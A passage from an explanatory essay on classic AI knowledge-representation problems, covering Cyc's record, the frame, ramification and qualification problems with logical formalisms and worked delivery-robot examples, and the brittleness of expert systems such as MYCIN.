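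Cycorp had published nothing of the kind. Davis expected that nearly all of Cyc's assertions were true, since people had written them, so checking their accuracy would reveal little. Measuring how much of common sense they covered was harder, because nobody knows how to measure common sense as a whole. He found an "astonishingly small" number of published examples of Cyc's reasoning, and most of those only combined facts about categories with restrictions on what can go with what. Researchers who needed real-world knowledge usually turned to Wikipedia or other resources, and Davis reports that even specialists in knowledge representation commonly considered Cyc a failure.

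Some evidence favors Cyc. It easily won a Defense Department competition for intelligent databases in 1998, and customers kept paying for it. One early prototype searched company records for violations of common sense, such as employees listed as hired before they were born. The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation that drains fluid from around the heart), and the system was meant to return the patients with the reasoning behind each choice. This required adding new information to the knowledge base and building a new interface, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* also lists the CIA, which wanted help forestalling terrorism, and Goldman Sachs, which wanted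 to detect insider trading.

In the passage Tsai quotes, Liu objects that all of Cyc's known commercial uses relied on standard methods that Oracle and IBM also sold, and that nothing shows Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage. Lenat had a partial answer. He said in 2019 that the Cleveland project needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were in Cyc before the project began. If so, the reuse he had promised happened in at least one hospital. Only a comparison with a purpose-built system would show whether the reused assertions mattered, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

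### Slow entry, logic, or learning that never began

Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and may never do so, and that there is no evidence it has general intelligence. Few would dispute this, but it does not explain what went wrong.

Hand entry was slow, but by Lenat's own count his team reached the planned million assertions in about eleven years. The estimates of how many were needed then grew, and in 2001 he hoped to have 100 million by 2007, which he thought would match what a typical person knows. Entering that many by hand at the 1995 rate would take 10,000 person-years. Both cost totals in the table work out at $100,000 per person-year, so the work would cost about a billion dollars, which a government could have paid but a company of Cycorp's size could not. The slowness of hand entry therefore explains why Cyc stayed incomplete, but not why the learning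 failed to start at either one million or 30 million assertions.

Logic may have been the wrong medium. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem, and it never went away. By 2010 Cyc's developers had switched off the most general inference engine, because the system ran faster without it, and were relying on more than a thousand specialised ones. Translating English into logic was a worse obstacle. In 2006 Cycorp reported on a system that turned text into logical sentences and checked them against what Cyc already contained. Human reviewers found only about half of the results correct. With that error rate, someone has to approve each sentence, which brings back the knowledge acquisition bottleneck that the critical mass was supposed to remove.

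These difficulties count against using logic to absorb ordinary text, but much less against using it to store statements that people need to check, such as tax rules, where the vocabulary is settled and a wrong answer is expensive.

Lenat's argument fails most clearly in its second and third steps. Language models have since learned from text without a hand-built store of common sense, and Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, acknowledge that these models do very well on tasks that require knowledge of the world. Much of what Lenat hoped to do with Cyc, including machine translation, speech recognition and grammar correction, has advanced a long way by other means. Everyday knowledge may be as important as he believed, but people did not have to write it down before machines could learn from text.

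Cyc's defenders later made different arguments for it. In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Cycorp argues that machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, needs large amounts of data and can't explain its results. Near the end of his life, Lenat proposed joining a common-sense engine like Cyc to large language models. This is a weaker claim than his original one, because the hand-written knowledge now supplements a system that has learned without it. Guha, who is not a neutral source, told Stanford Magazine that techniques for representing context and reasoning at scale have their roots in Cyc.

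Chaudhri and colleagues want to try again with a public collection of knowledge that people can examine and verify, with a record of where each item came from and the context in which it holds. Their proposal came out of a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers, many of whom have spent their careers on this kind of knowledge. Cyc's restricted licence had kept outsiders from building on it, and the free version, OpenCyc, contained only a small fraction of the whole. The new resource would be open and divided into modules that an engineer could install as easily as a software library. Contributors could write in several formal languages instead of agreeing on one, and language models might help draft the material.

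A module on spatial reasoning could be useful before anyone had written one on medicine, so the proposal does not depend on reaching a critical mass of knowledge. But knowledge written in one formalism is still hard to use in another, and volunteers would have to maintain modules that other people's programs depend on. The need for shared modules is clearest in robotics, where, according to Chaudhri and colleagues, each project still builds its own knowledge of the world from scratch, as Fikes and Nilsson did for their rooms and boxes.

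## The frame problem: stating what an action leaves unchanged

A robot needs to know what its actions leave unchanged. When the delivery robot moves from room 2 to room 1, box 2 stays where it is. People never mention this, but a program that reasons only by logic cannot take it for granted. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified this problem in 1969 and named it the frame problem. Gryz, in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, calls it a "roadblock" for attempts to formalise common sense. Philosophers later used the name for the much broader question of how any thinking thing picks out what matters from everything it knows.

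### Why logic does not keep box 2 in place

McCarthy and Hayes worked in the situation calculus, a form of first-order logic for worlds that change only through named actions. A situation is a history of actions. `S0` is the start, before anything has happened, and `do(a, s)` is the situation that results from doing action `a` in situation `s`. Every fluent has a situation as its last argument, so "box 2 is in room 2 at the start" becomes `In(box2, room2, S0)`. The author describes what each action changes in effect axioms. For moving from room x to room y, leaving out the preconditions and the passage, these are:

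```
RobotIn(y, do(move(x, y), s))
¬RobotIn(x, do(move(x, y), s))
```

The sign ¬ means "not". Suppose the robot moves from room 2 to room 1, and call the resulting situation `S1`. The axioms imply that the robot is in room 1 in `S1`, but they don't imply that box 2 is still in room 2. A logical conclusion must hold in every world that fits the axioms, and these axioms fit a world in which box 2 slides into room 3 whenever the robot moves.

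This ruins the five-step delivery plan. Its second step, picking up box 1, requires box 1 to be in room 1 and the robot's hand to be empty. Both were true in `S0`, but the planner cannot prove either in `S1`.

The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, which state what each action leaves alone:

```
In(b, r, s) → In(b, r, do(move(x, y), s))
```

In other words, a box that was in a room before the robot moved is still there afterwards. A companion axiom has to rule out boxes appearing in rooms where they were not before. The programmer then needs similar pairs for `holding` and `hand-empty`, and for the other actions. Brachman and Levesque (2005, *Actions*) and Soutchanski (2025, *Introduction to Situation Calculus*) both put the total at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents, because most actions leave most fluents unchanged. The delivery robot has three actions and four fluents (not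 counting `joins` and `open`, which never change), so it needs up to 24 of these axioms. A domain with 100 actions and 200 fluents needs about 40,000, more than six times the number of rules XCON had in 1987. Each new action adds up to 400 more.

Some frame axioms are also easy to get wrong. Dropping a fragile object may break it but does not break other objects, so Brachman and Levesque's axiom about things staying unbroken needs an exception for the fragile object dropped. Leaving out an axiom makes some plans unprovable, but each axiom included gives the theorem prover more to search through. An earlier planner by Cordell Green, which relied entirely on theorem proving, could solve only trivial problems, and Fikes and Nilsson blamed the frame problem for this failure.

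### The STRIPS convention

STRIPS avoided the axioms by updating its model without logical inference. To apply an operator, the program removes the facts on the operator's delete list, adds those on its add list and leaves the rest unchanged, so it never has to prove anything about box 2. Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the John McDermott who wrote XCON) called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, most symbolic AI programs adopted some version of it.

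The convention works well when the model is a plain list of facts, but it can go wrong when the model contains anything more complicated. Suppose the model also includes the statement "box 1 is in room 1 or room 2". When the robot picks up box 1, the program deletes the fact that the box is in room 1. The either-or statement stays in the model because it is not on the delete list, but it is now false, since the box is in the gripper and in neither room. Logicians wanted to state persistence as a premise that a program could reason with, even when its knowledge was incomplete.

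### Default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

Researchers wanted to assume, roughly, that a fact stays true unless there is reason to think otherwise. Such a rule has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, moving an object usually leaves its colour unchanged, but moving it into a pot of paint does not. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In the late 1970s and 1980s, researchers developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

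In McCarthy's version, a fact persists through an event unless a predicate marks it as abnormal with respect to that event. A technique called circumscription keeps only the models of the axioms with no avoidable abnormalities. He expected this to solve the frame problem. Hanks and McDermott (1986) tested whether it did in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, using an example that researchers now call the Yale shooting problem.

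A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded, and that shooting a person with a loaded gun kills them, which is abnormal with respect to staying alive. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the person should die. But two models pass the test:

| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
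| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | The shot ends "alive" | The wait ends "loaded" |

Each model has exactly one abnormality, which can't be removed, so circumscription provides no basis for choosing between them. It implies only that the person ends up alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other nonmonotonic logics, one of them McDermott's own, and with a different way of representing time.

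The unintended model comes from reasoning backwards. If we start at the end and assume that the shot changed nothing, the gun cannot have been loaded, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, and Lifschitz devised a form of circumscription that lets the author specify that order. Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied. Preferring late abnormalities gives the right answer here, but if years pass between the loading and the shot, it is reasonable to suspect that the gun is no longer loaded. They also pointed out that someone had to know which conclusions were sensible before choosing this preference, so the elaborate logic only reproduced what that person already knew.

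### Reiter's successor state axioms

The frame problem can also be solved without default reasoning, by listing the actions that could have caused each kind of change. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* credits Andrew Haas with this idea, in 1987. For example, if the robot was holding a box and no longer is, it must have put the box down. Every other action therefore leaves the box in the gripper, so this one axiom replaces a separate frame axiom for each of those actions.

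In 1991 Raymond Reiter, who had also formulated the closed-world assumption, turned this into a general recipe. For each fluent F, the author collects all the circumstances in which an action makes F true into one condition, P, and all those in which an action makes it false into another, N. The author then assumes that these lists are complete. The effect axioms and this assumption combine into a successor state axiom:

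```
F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ P(x, a, s) ∨ [ F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s) ]
```

F is true after an action if and only if (↔) the action made it true, or (∨) it was already true and (∧) the action did not make it false. For the location of a box, this becomes:

```
In(b, r, do(a, s)) ↔ a = putdown(b, r)
                     ∨ [ In(b, r, s) ∧ a ≠ pickup(b, r) ]
```

Moving the robot from room 2 to room 1 is neither a put-down nor a pick-up. Box 2 was in room 2 before the move, so by the second line it is still in room 2 afterwards. The axiom covers all actions at once, including any the author adds later, provided those do not move boxes.

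The delivery robot now needs seven axioms, one for each of its four fluents and one precondition axiom for each of its three actions. The larger domain needs 300 axioms instead of 40,000, and the 300 also state the effects and preconditions, which the 40,000 frame axioms did not include. The method also needs axioms stating that differently named actions are different, and that an action with different arguments is a different action. For 100 actions that makes 5,050, but a program can generate them from the list of names. Brachman and Levesque add that the successor state axioms stay manageable in length, because the length of each depends on how many actions affect its fluent, and usually few do.

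The Yale shooting problem disappears as well. No action in the story unloads the gun, so under the axiom for "loaded" it stays loaded during the wait, and the shot is fatal.

Soutchanski warns that Reiter's method solves the frame problem only "sometimes". It requires actions to happen one at a time and have definite results, which excludes tossing a coin, and the basic version cannot represent how long anything takes. Whoever writes the axioms must also have found every way a fluent can change. STRIPS relied on the same assumption, but Reiter stated it explicitly in the logic.

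A short description also doesn't guarantee quick reasoning. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the problem of representing what stays the same from the problem of inferring it, and credits successor state axioms with solving only the first. In the delivery domain, 12 facts can change. To find all of them after the five-step plan, a program that applied the axioms one step at a time would need 60 applications, mostly to establish that a fact had not changed. STRIPS just leaves the unchanged facts in its list. Thielscher's alternative, the fluent calculus, brings something similar into logic by describing how an action changes the state as a whole.

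By the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, the technical problem is now "more-or-less solved", even for researchers who work strictly in logic.

### Indirect effects

The ramification problem is the difficulty of accounting for an action's indirect effects. Suppose box 1 contains a parcel, and the model records that the parcel is in room 1. The robot carries the box to room 3 and puts it down. The `put-down` action adds the fact that box 1 is in room 3, but its listed effects don't include the parcel's location, so under the STRIPS convention the model still records the parcel as being in room 1. A planner with the goal of getting the parcel to room 3 would not find that moving the box achieves it.

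The original delivery model avoids a similar error because it treats a carried box as being in no room. Otherwise every `move` would have to change the box's location along with the robot's.

An author could correct the parcel's location by adding its movement to the effects of `put-down`. But boxes may contain other boxes, and forklifts and lifts move them too, so the author would have to make a similar addition to every action that can move a container. A general constraint that anything inside a box is in the same room as the box may seem neater, but it does not determine what happens. When the box arrives in room 3, either the parcel has come with it, or the parcel has stayed in room 1 and is no longer inside the box. Both outcomes satisfy the constraint, and each changes one fact about the parcel. Much as in the Yale shooting problem, a general preference for fewer changes does not favor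 the sensible outcome over the silly one. The author has to specify that a box's movement causes its contents to move.

Reiter's basic method requires the author to work out all such effects beforehand and write them into the effect axioms, which Soutchanski calls a strong assumption. This work is manageable when the dependencies are not circular, as with parcels in boxes, but becomes harder when each of several quantities depends on the others.

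### Dennett's robots and the problem of relevance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates the broader puzzle with three robots. Each robot's spare battery is in a room, on a wagon that also holds a time bomb. The first robot knows the bomb is on the wagon, but it pulls the wagon out to save the battery without working out that the bomb will come too. Its designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot can label implications as irrelevant, but it is still listing thousands of things to ignore when its bomb explodes.

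Only the robot that drags the bomb out has a ramification problem, and Dennett traces its mistake to the STRIPS convention. The other two have a relevance problem, because they need to consider the few facts that matter without checking every other fact to rule it out. Better information would not solve this. Dennett imagines a robot that is given the correct probability of every effect of its actions, including 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon, but still has to find that item among all the rest before the bomb explodes. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem this broadly, as the problem of explaining how a system without magic can respond to what is relevant in its context.

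Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, thought the problem might be impossible to solve within computational theories of the mind. Almost anything a person knows can turn out to bear on a question, much as evidence from an unexpected field can overturn a scientific theory, so nobody can say in advance what is relevant. He compared the robot to Hamlet, because it has to know when to stop thinking. Fodor also questioned the idea that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so that flicking the switch changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Reiter's axioms can describe this change briefly, but assuming by default that facts persist is sensible only with a well-chosen vocabulary, and Fodor wanted to know what makes a vocabulary the right one.

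Murray Shanahan, who spent years on the logical problem and wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, argues in one of his replies to Fodor that access to a vast store of knowledge does not have to be slow. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins among billions of pages in a fraction of a second. Shanahan concedes that this does not explain the harder part, which is how a system could discover that it needed to look up bananas and mandolins.

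His other reply, written with the psychologist Bernard Baars, addresses that part. According to Conscious Entities' *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), they observe that the original problem arose in systems that relied only on formal logic to reach conclusions, an approach that few people still expected to succeed. They propose that the brain has many specialist processes running in parallel, each monitoring for matters within its own competence. These processes can share their output through a "global workspace", where the others can use it. In Dennett's room, a process that monitors danger might send information about the bomb to the workspace without anything having to consider the colour of the walls. This is a gain because it removes the central reasoner that had to go through every fact in turn. Fodor could still ask how each specialist recognises that its knowledge applies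 in an unfamiliar case. The proposal describes an arrangement in which that could happen but does little to explain how it does.

Drew McDermott argued more modestly that people also overlook consequences, so a robot that sometimes misses one is no worse than we are. That lowers the standard a robot must meet, but as Fodor replied, it does not explain which consequences the robot should consider and which it can ignore.

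### Whether the frame problem stopped anyone

The narrow problem obstructed planners built entirely on theorem proving, like Green's. Dennett adds that an early version of Shakey, the robot for which Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS, could manage with frame axioms only because its world had so few features. But Nilsson and Fikes had a practical way around the problem by 1970, before the expert-system boom began. Most expert systems did not model actions, so the frame problem cannot explain their decline.

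There is little sign that the relevance problem caused engineering failures either. Neither XCON's mistakes nor MYCIN's absence from clinics came from a program getting stuck reasoning about irrelevant facts. The builders of both had already decided what was relevant when they chose the vocabulary, much as eleven predicates determined everything that STRIPS could consider in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly says that researchers who only want useful programs can ignore Fodor's objections. Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) goes further and describes the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to one another.

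Most systems avoided the relevance problem because their builders chose a small vocabulary, but this meant the programs could not consider anything the builders had left out. Cyc is the most likely exception, because it was meant to apply general knowledge to any subject. Its engine had to find the few useful assertions among a vast number. Its developers' turn to contexts and specialised engines suggests that they were struggling with relevance, although we can't tell from Cyc's record whether the difficulty was relevance or the ordinary slowness of inference in an expressive logic.

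### Persistence in learned models

A learned world model trains on many recorded examples to predict the next state from the current one and an action. It has no frame axioms because nobody describes its actions in logical sentences. Most things stay the same between states in the training examples, so the model can learn persistence from them. Its designer can also have it predict only what changes and copy the rest, which amounts to the STRIPS convention with learned effects. The model can also learn indirect effects from the examples, such as parcels moving with their boxes, without anyone writing a rule for them.

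A learned model can wrongly predict that an unaffected fact has changed, whereas STRIPS preserves every fact that an operator does not mention. Suppose a model predicts each of 200 facts correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then has about an 82% chance of getting all 200 right after one action, and about a 37% chance of making no errors over five actions. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and an agent can correct many of them if it can look at the room again, but it cannot do this when it makes a long plan entirely in advance. Some philosophers argue that the relevance problem also arises for neural networks, because a network still has to respond to the right features of an unfamiliar situation.

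The design of learned models does not show whether the models of 2025 and 2026 reliably keep track of unchanged facts. Success at whole tasks is weak evidence that they do, because an agent may look again instead of remembering. A more direct test is to give a model a long series of actions and then ask where the untouched boxes are, without letting it check.

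## The qualification problem: stating everything an action requires

A planner can have perfect rules about what its actions change and leave alone, and still produce a plan that fails because its programmer forgot something an action requires. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates this with a rowboat. Crossing a river in one requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However long the list gets, somebody can always add to it. McCarthy imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who rejects the solution because the boat might leak. Once the puzzle rules out leaks, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

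The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, it affects almost any common-sense generalisation, and philosophers know it from claims that hold only "other things being equal".

### Why a longer list does not solve it

The frame problem involves only the actions and fluents in the model, whereas the conditions for crossing a river also include things for which the model has no predicate.

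A missing precondition makes a planner accept plans that fail, whereas a missing frame axiom keeps it from proving that some good plans work.

Adding preconditions also causes problems. Suppose the delivery robot's `pick-up` action also requires that the box is not stuck to the floor, that it is not too heavy, and that the gripper works. A planner that reasons in logic must now prove three more facts before every pick-up. If it doesn't know whether box 1 is stuck, it can't use the action. Sending the robot to check first helps only a little, because conditions can change after the check. In another of McCarthy's examples, a car won't start because of a potato in its tailpipe. Thielscher points out in *The Qualification Problem* that a driver who has checked the tailpipe can't be sure it stays clear during the walk to the driver's seat.

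PDDL's closed-world assumption removes the need to prove that a box isn't stuck, but it does so crudely. Unless the initial facts include `(stuck box1)`, the planner treats the box as free, even if nobody has checked.

In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith separate three difficulties: the language may be unable to express a condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, and there may be too many to check each time the program considers an action. They set aside the first and propose handling the other two by replacing lists of obstacles with general constraints. In a world of 100 blocks, each block has 99 places it cannot go because another block is there, which makes 9,900 obstacles to record. A single constraint, that no two blocks can be in the same place, covers them all. The program works out an action's result as if nothing could go wrong, then rejects the action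 if the result violates the constraint.

The programmer still has to specify which constraints can block which actions. The constraint that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust doesn't determine whether a potato in the tailpipe will stop the engine or the engine will blow out the potato.

### Assuming that nothing is wrong

The main answer from logic is default reasoning, in which the program assumes that nothing abnormal will interfere unless it has evidence otherwise. Under McCarthy's rule, the boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. He concedes that such a rule looks empty, because it seems to mean only that a tool works unless it doesn't. But it is useful in practice because it prompts a program to make a plan that uses the tool.

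For the delivery robot, the rules might look like this:

```
1.  RobotIn(r, s) ∧ In(b, r, s) ∧ HandEmpty(s)
      ∧ ¬Ab(pickup(b, r), s)  →  Holding(b, do(pickup(b, r), s))
2.  Stuck(b, s)  →  Ab(pickup(b, r), s)
3.  TooHeavy(b)  →  Ab(pickup(b, r), s)
```

`Ab` means that something abnormal stops the action. Rules 2 and 3 give the obstacles that the author has thought of. In ordinary logic they are not enough to prove that a pick-up will work, because `Ab` could be true for some other reason, such as a jammed gripper. Circumscription adds the assumption that a predicate is true only where the facts force it to be. For a predicate P and a collection of facts A(P), McCarthy writes this as:

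```
A(Φ) ∧ ∀x [Φ(x) → P(x)]  →  ∀x [P(x) → Φ(x)]
```

Φ is any condition one might try in place of P. If the facts still hold with Φ in P's place, and P covers every case that Φ covers, then Φ and P cover exactly the same cases. P therefore covers only a minimal set of cases that fits the facts.

Suppose the robot is in room 1 with an empty hand and is about to pick up box 1. The reasoning goes as follows:

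1. Take rules 2 and 3, applied to this pick-up, as the facts, and `Ab` as the predicate P.
2. For Φ, try a condition that is never true.
3. With Φ in place of `Ab`, rule 2 holds only if box 1 is not stuck, and rule 3 holds only if it is not too heavy.
4. Suppose the model contains both of these facts. Then Φ fits the rules, and since it covers no cases at all, `Ab` trivially covers every case that Φ does.
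5. It follows that Φ covers every case of `Ab`. But Φ covers none, so nothing abnormal stops the pick-up, and by rule 1 the robot will be holding box 1.

If the model doesn't include the facts in step 4, the program can also circumscribe `Stuck` and `TooHeavy`, which assumes that the box is stuck or too heavy only if the known facts imply it.

If someone then reports that box 1 is stuck, the never-true Φ no longer satisfies rule 2, and the program withdraws its conclusion without anyone editing a rule. A programmer who learns of a new obstacle can add a rule like 2 or 3 without changing rule 1. McCarthy calls such a conclusion a conjecture because it is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

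### What the author still has to supply

Circumscription can't derive the fact that glue holds boxes down. A programmer has to write that rule and decide what kind of abnormality it describes. McCarthy (1985) observes in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* that every object is abnormal in some way. A penguin is an abnormal bird because it can't fly, but a program should still conclude that it has feathers. He therefore gives `Ab` separate "aspects", one for flying and another for feathers, which the programmer must choose.

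The author must also specify which predicates the program may adjust to make abnormalities rarer. In McCarthy's example, flying must be adjustable, because the rules are meant to determine what flies. If the program may also adjust which things are birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries, it eliminates every abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. McCarthy suggested storing these instructions in a separate "policy" database, but admitted he found this somewhat unsatisfactory.

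Exceptions also have exceptions, and each one makes the rule for an action more complicated. In Ginsberg and Smith's example, a robot can't move block A to a place that block B occupies. But if a rod connects the two blocks, B moves out of the way as A arrives, unless a third block is behind B.

Even with good rules, minimising abnormality can give the wrong answer. Suppose a robot glues a block to a table and then tries to lift the block. The gluing should work and the lifting should fail. But the rules also allow the gluing to fail for no reason and the lifting to succeed. Each case contains one abnormality, so circumscription doesn't rule out either, much as in the Yale shooting problem. Vladimir Lifschitz found this flaw in 1987. Thielscher's remedy assumes away only the abnormalities that nothing has caused. The glue causes the block to be immovable, so the program keeps that abnormality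 and rejects the unexplained failure of the gluing. Whoever writes the rules then has to specify what causes what.

### Counting failures instead of listing causes

Default reasoning also hides how small risks add up. Tenenberg and Weber, in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, illustrate this with a lottery. It is reasonable to assume that any given ticket will lose, but together these assumptions imply that nobody wins. Likewise, a program that assumes by default that a car will start can conclude that it will start every time, and so that nobody ever needs to replace the battery.

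They propose recording how often an action succeeds. In their example, a car starts 95% of the time when someone turns the key, but only 70% of the time in cold weather. The other 5% includes flat batteries, potatoes in the tailpipe and obstacles nobody has thought of, each in proportion to how often it happens. If the agent learns that there is a potato in the tailpipe, it uses the success rate for cars in that condition, which they put at no more than 10%. Exceptions to exceptions work the same way, so a car with a potato but two tailpipes has its own rate.

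With these rates, an agent can estimate the chance that a whole plan works. If each step fails with probability p for a reason outside the model, and the failures are independent, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Unmodelled failures per step | 5 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |

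All nine plans could be correct given the model. For a 30-step plan to succeed 90% of the time, no more than about one step in 285 can fail, assuming steps fail independently. At the same failure rate, more runs succeed if failures share a cause, such as a flat battery, because the failures cluster in fewer runs.

McCarthy had argued against using probabilities on the grounds that people plan a river crossing without considering sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. Tenenberg and Weber's method largely avoids this objection, because an overall success rate requires no such list. It does require records of similar attempts, and someone has to decide which attempts count as similar. A success rate based on a robot's 10,000 pick-ups in one warehouse is useful there but may be badly wrong in a hospital. A failure rate also doesn't identify what went wrong,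 which the agent needs to know to recover.

### Monitoring and replanning

Engineers can instead accept that some actions will fail and have the agent compare its sensor readings with the model's predictions after each action. If they differ in a way that affects the plan, the agent corrects its model and plans again from its current state. An explicit goal makes replanning easy because the goal stays the same and only the initial facts change.

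Suppose a shut door stops the delivery robot at step 4. If the robot updates only its own position, the planner will return the same last two steps and the robot will drive at the door again. It needs an explanation for the failure. Thielscher's method first treats a failure as an accident and retries the action. After a second failure, it concludes that there is a lasting fault. The method also allows possible faults to be ranked, such as treating a broken gripper as more likely than an immovable block. Thielscher reports that a programming language based on these ideas has successfully controlled robots. The delivery robot would record the door as shut after its second attempt. With no action for opening doors, it would then find no plan and could ask a person for help.

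Language models can now do some of this repair. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model the PDDL files behind a failed plan and asks it to write new ones that start from the failed step. If the problem can't be solved with the available information, the model has to suggest a subgoal or infer what is missing.

Monitoring works well when the agent can see a failure and undo it. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 5% chance of failing, but the robot always notices and can try again. A 30-step plan then eventually succeeds, after about 32 attempts on average, whereas without monitoring it would succeed only 21% of the time. But if one failure in five is irreversible, such as dropping a glass instrument, the chance of finishing is only about 73%, and more retries can't raise it. The agent has to foresee such failures and avoid them,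 which again requires knowing what can go wrong.

Some failures also go unnoticed. If a parcel falls out of box 1 on the way and the robot can sense boxes but not parcels, everything it can check will match its predictions. In other cases the evidence comes too late, such as when a patient reacts badly to a drug they have already swallowed.

Logicians have done little to help agents reason about failure in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual theories don't distinguish actions that nobody could even attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, from actions that a person can attempt but should expect to fail, such as withdrawing more money than an account holds.

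### Whether learned models have the same problem

One view is that the qualification problem affects only models that must state their conditions in words. McCarthy described it as a problem with sentences, which would need an impractical number of qualifications. A model that has learned from a million attempts to start cars contains no such sentences. It can respond to things nobody named, such as an odd engine noise, and can predict that a car will probably start without first proving that the tailpipe is clear. Its predictions can also include a failure rate for everything it can't detect, much like Tenenberg and Weber's statistics.

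The opposing view is that every finite model has to predict from limited information. A picture taken from the driver's seat doesn't show the tailpipe, whether a person or a model interprets it. If two situations look identical to a model and an action works in only one of them, no amount of training will let it predict both outcomes correctly. Rare obstacles may also be missing from the training data. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (2025) similarly argues that much common sense comes from dealing with the physical world and that text, which language models learn from, captures it only in part.

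Some experimental evidence suggests that learned models have trouble with preconditions. *ProRAC* (2025) found that language models sometimes failed to recognise that an action's preconditions were all satisfied, and sometimes wrongly rejected an action because they had added preconditions of their own. The paper links both errors to the qualification problem. The link is loose, because the models misapplied a description that listed the preconditions, whereas McCarthy's problem is about conditions that no description includes. The tests also used models such as DeepSeek-V3, and much stronger ones now exist.

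The two views are about different parts of the problem. No finite agent can be certain that an action will work, however it got its model. But only models that state their conditions explicitly require someone to write those conditions down and the planner to prove them, and this work made hand-built planners hard to extend. Explicit conditions help when someone discovers a rare obstacle, because one new rule then applies to every later plan, whereas a model that learns only from examples may need to see the obstacle many times. This advantage is smaller when the comparison is with a language model, because a user can describe the obstacle to it in a sentence, although it may not apply that sentence as reliably as a planner applies a rule.

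## Failures outside the modelled domain

If a potato in the tailpipe stops a car from starting, a programmer who hears about it can add a rule. But hand-built systems also met cases that their vocabulary could not describe, and they often produced an answer anyway. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, calls such systems brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations.

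A brittle failure is an abrupt loss of competence, often without warning, on a case the builders did not foresee. If XCON puts a module in the wrong slot, the error is an ordinary one, because the order is of a familiar kind, the program's vocabulary can describe the right answer, and a specialist can correct the program by adding a rule. Good test scores do little to rule out brittleness, because testers usually take their cases from the domain the builders had in mind. MYCIN's trial, for instance, used only patients with meningitis, which it was built to treat.

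### MYCIN and cholera

McCarthy's example is a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. If a user enters this, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because cholera patients also need treatment for diarrhoea. The failure develops in stages:

1. The user describes the case in words that MYCIN accepts. Its vocabulary covers bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, so this looks like any other infection.
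2. Whatever the vocabulary omits disappears from the case. MYCIN has no concept of illness or death, so it cannot represent a patient who may not live for two weeks.
3. The program reasons as if the omitted facts were false. In a planner, the closed-world assumption does this outright. In MYCIN, no rule can mention the danger, so the danger cannot count against a treatment.
4. The remaining facts match the rules, and inference runs as usual.
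5. The recommendation appears in the same form as a good one.

MYCIN had no entry for the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program's builders had finished. When a user entered the organism, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". That is inconvenient, but a doctor who sees it knows to look elsewhere. The cholera answer is more dangerous because MYCIN's vocabulary contained every word the user entered and lacked only the relevant concept.

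McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment, so MYCIN could still be useful to someone with the common sense it lacked. Experts he asked disagreed about whether it could be sold to doctors. Some thought it could if somebody kept it up to date with new discoveries, while others considered it far from usable because it had no way to detect when a case was beyond its limits.

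### A trolley and a painted floor

The delivery robot can fail in a similar way. Suppose someone leaves a trolley across the archway when the robot is in room 2, about to fetch box 1 from room 1. The model has types for rooms, boxes and passages, but not for trolleys. If the vision software has to give every object one of these types, it might choose the closest match and record the trolley as a third box in room 2. Boxes never block passages in this model, and the archway is still recorded as open, so the planner returns the usual five steps and the robot drives into the trolley.

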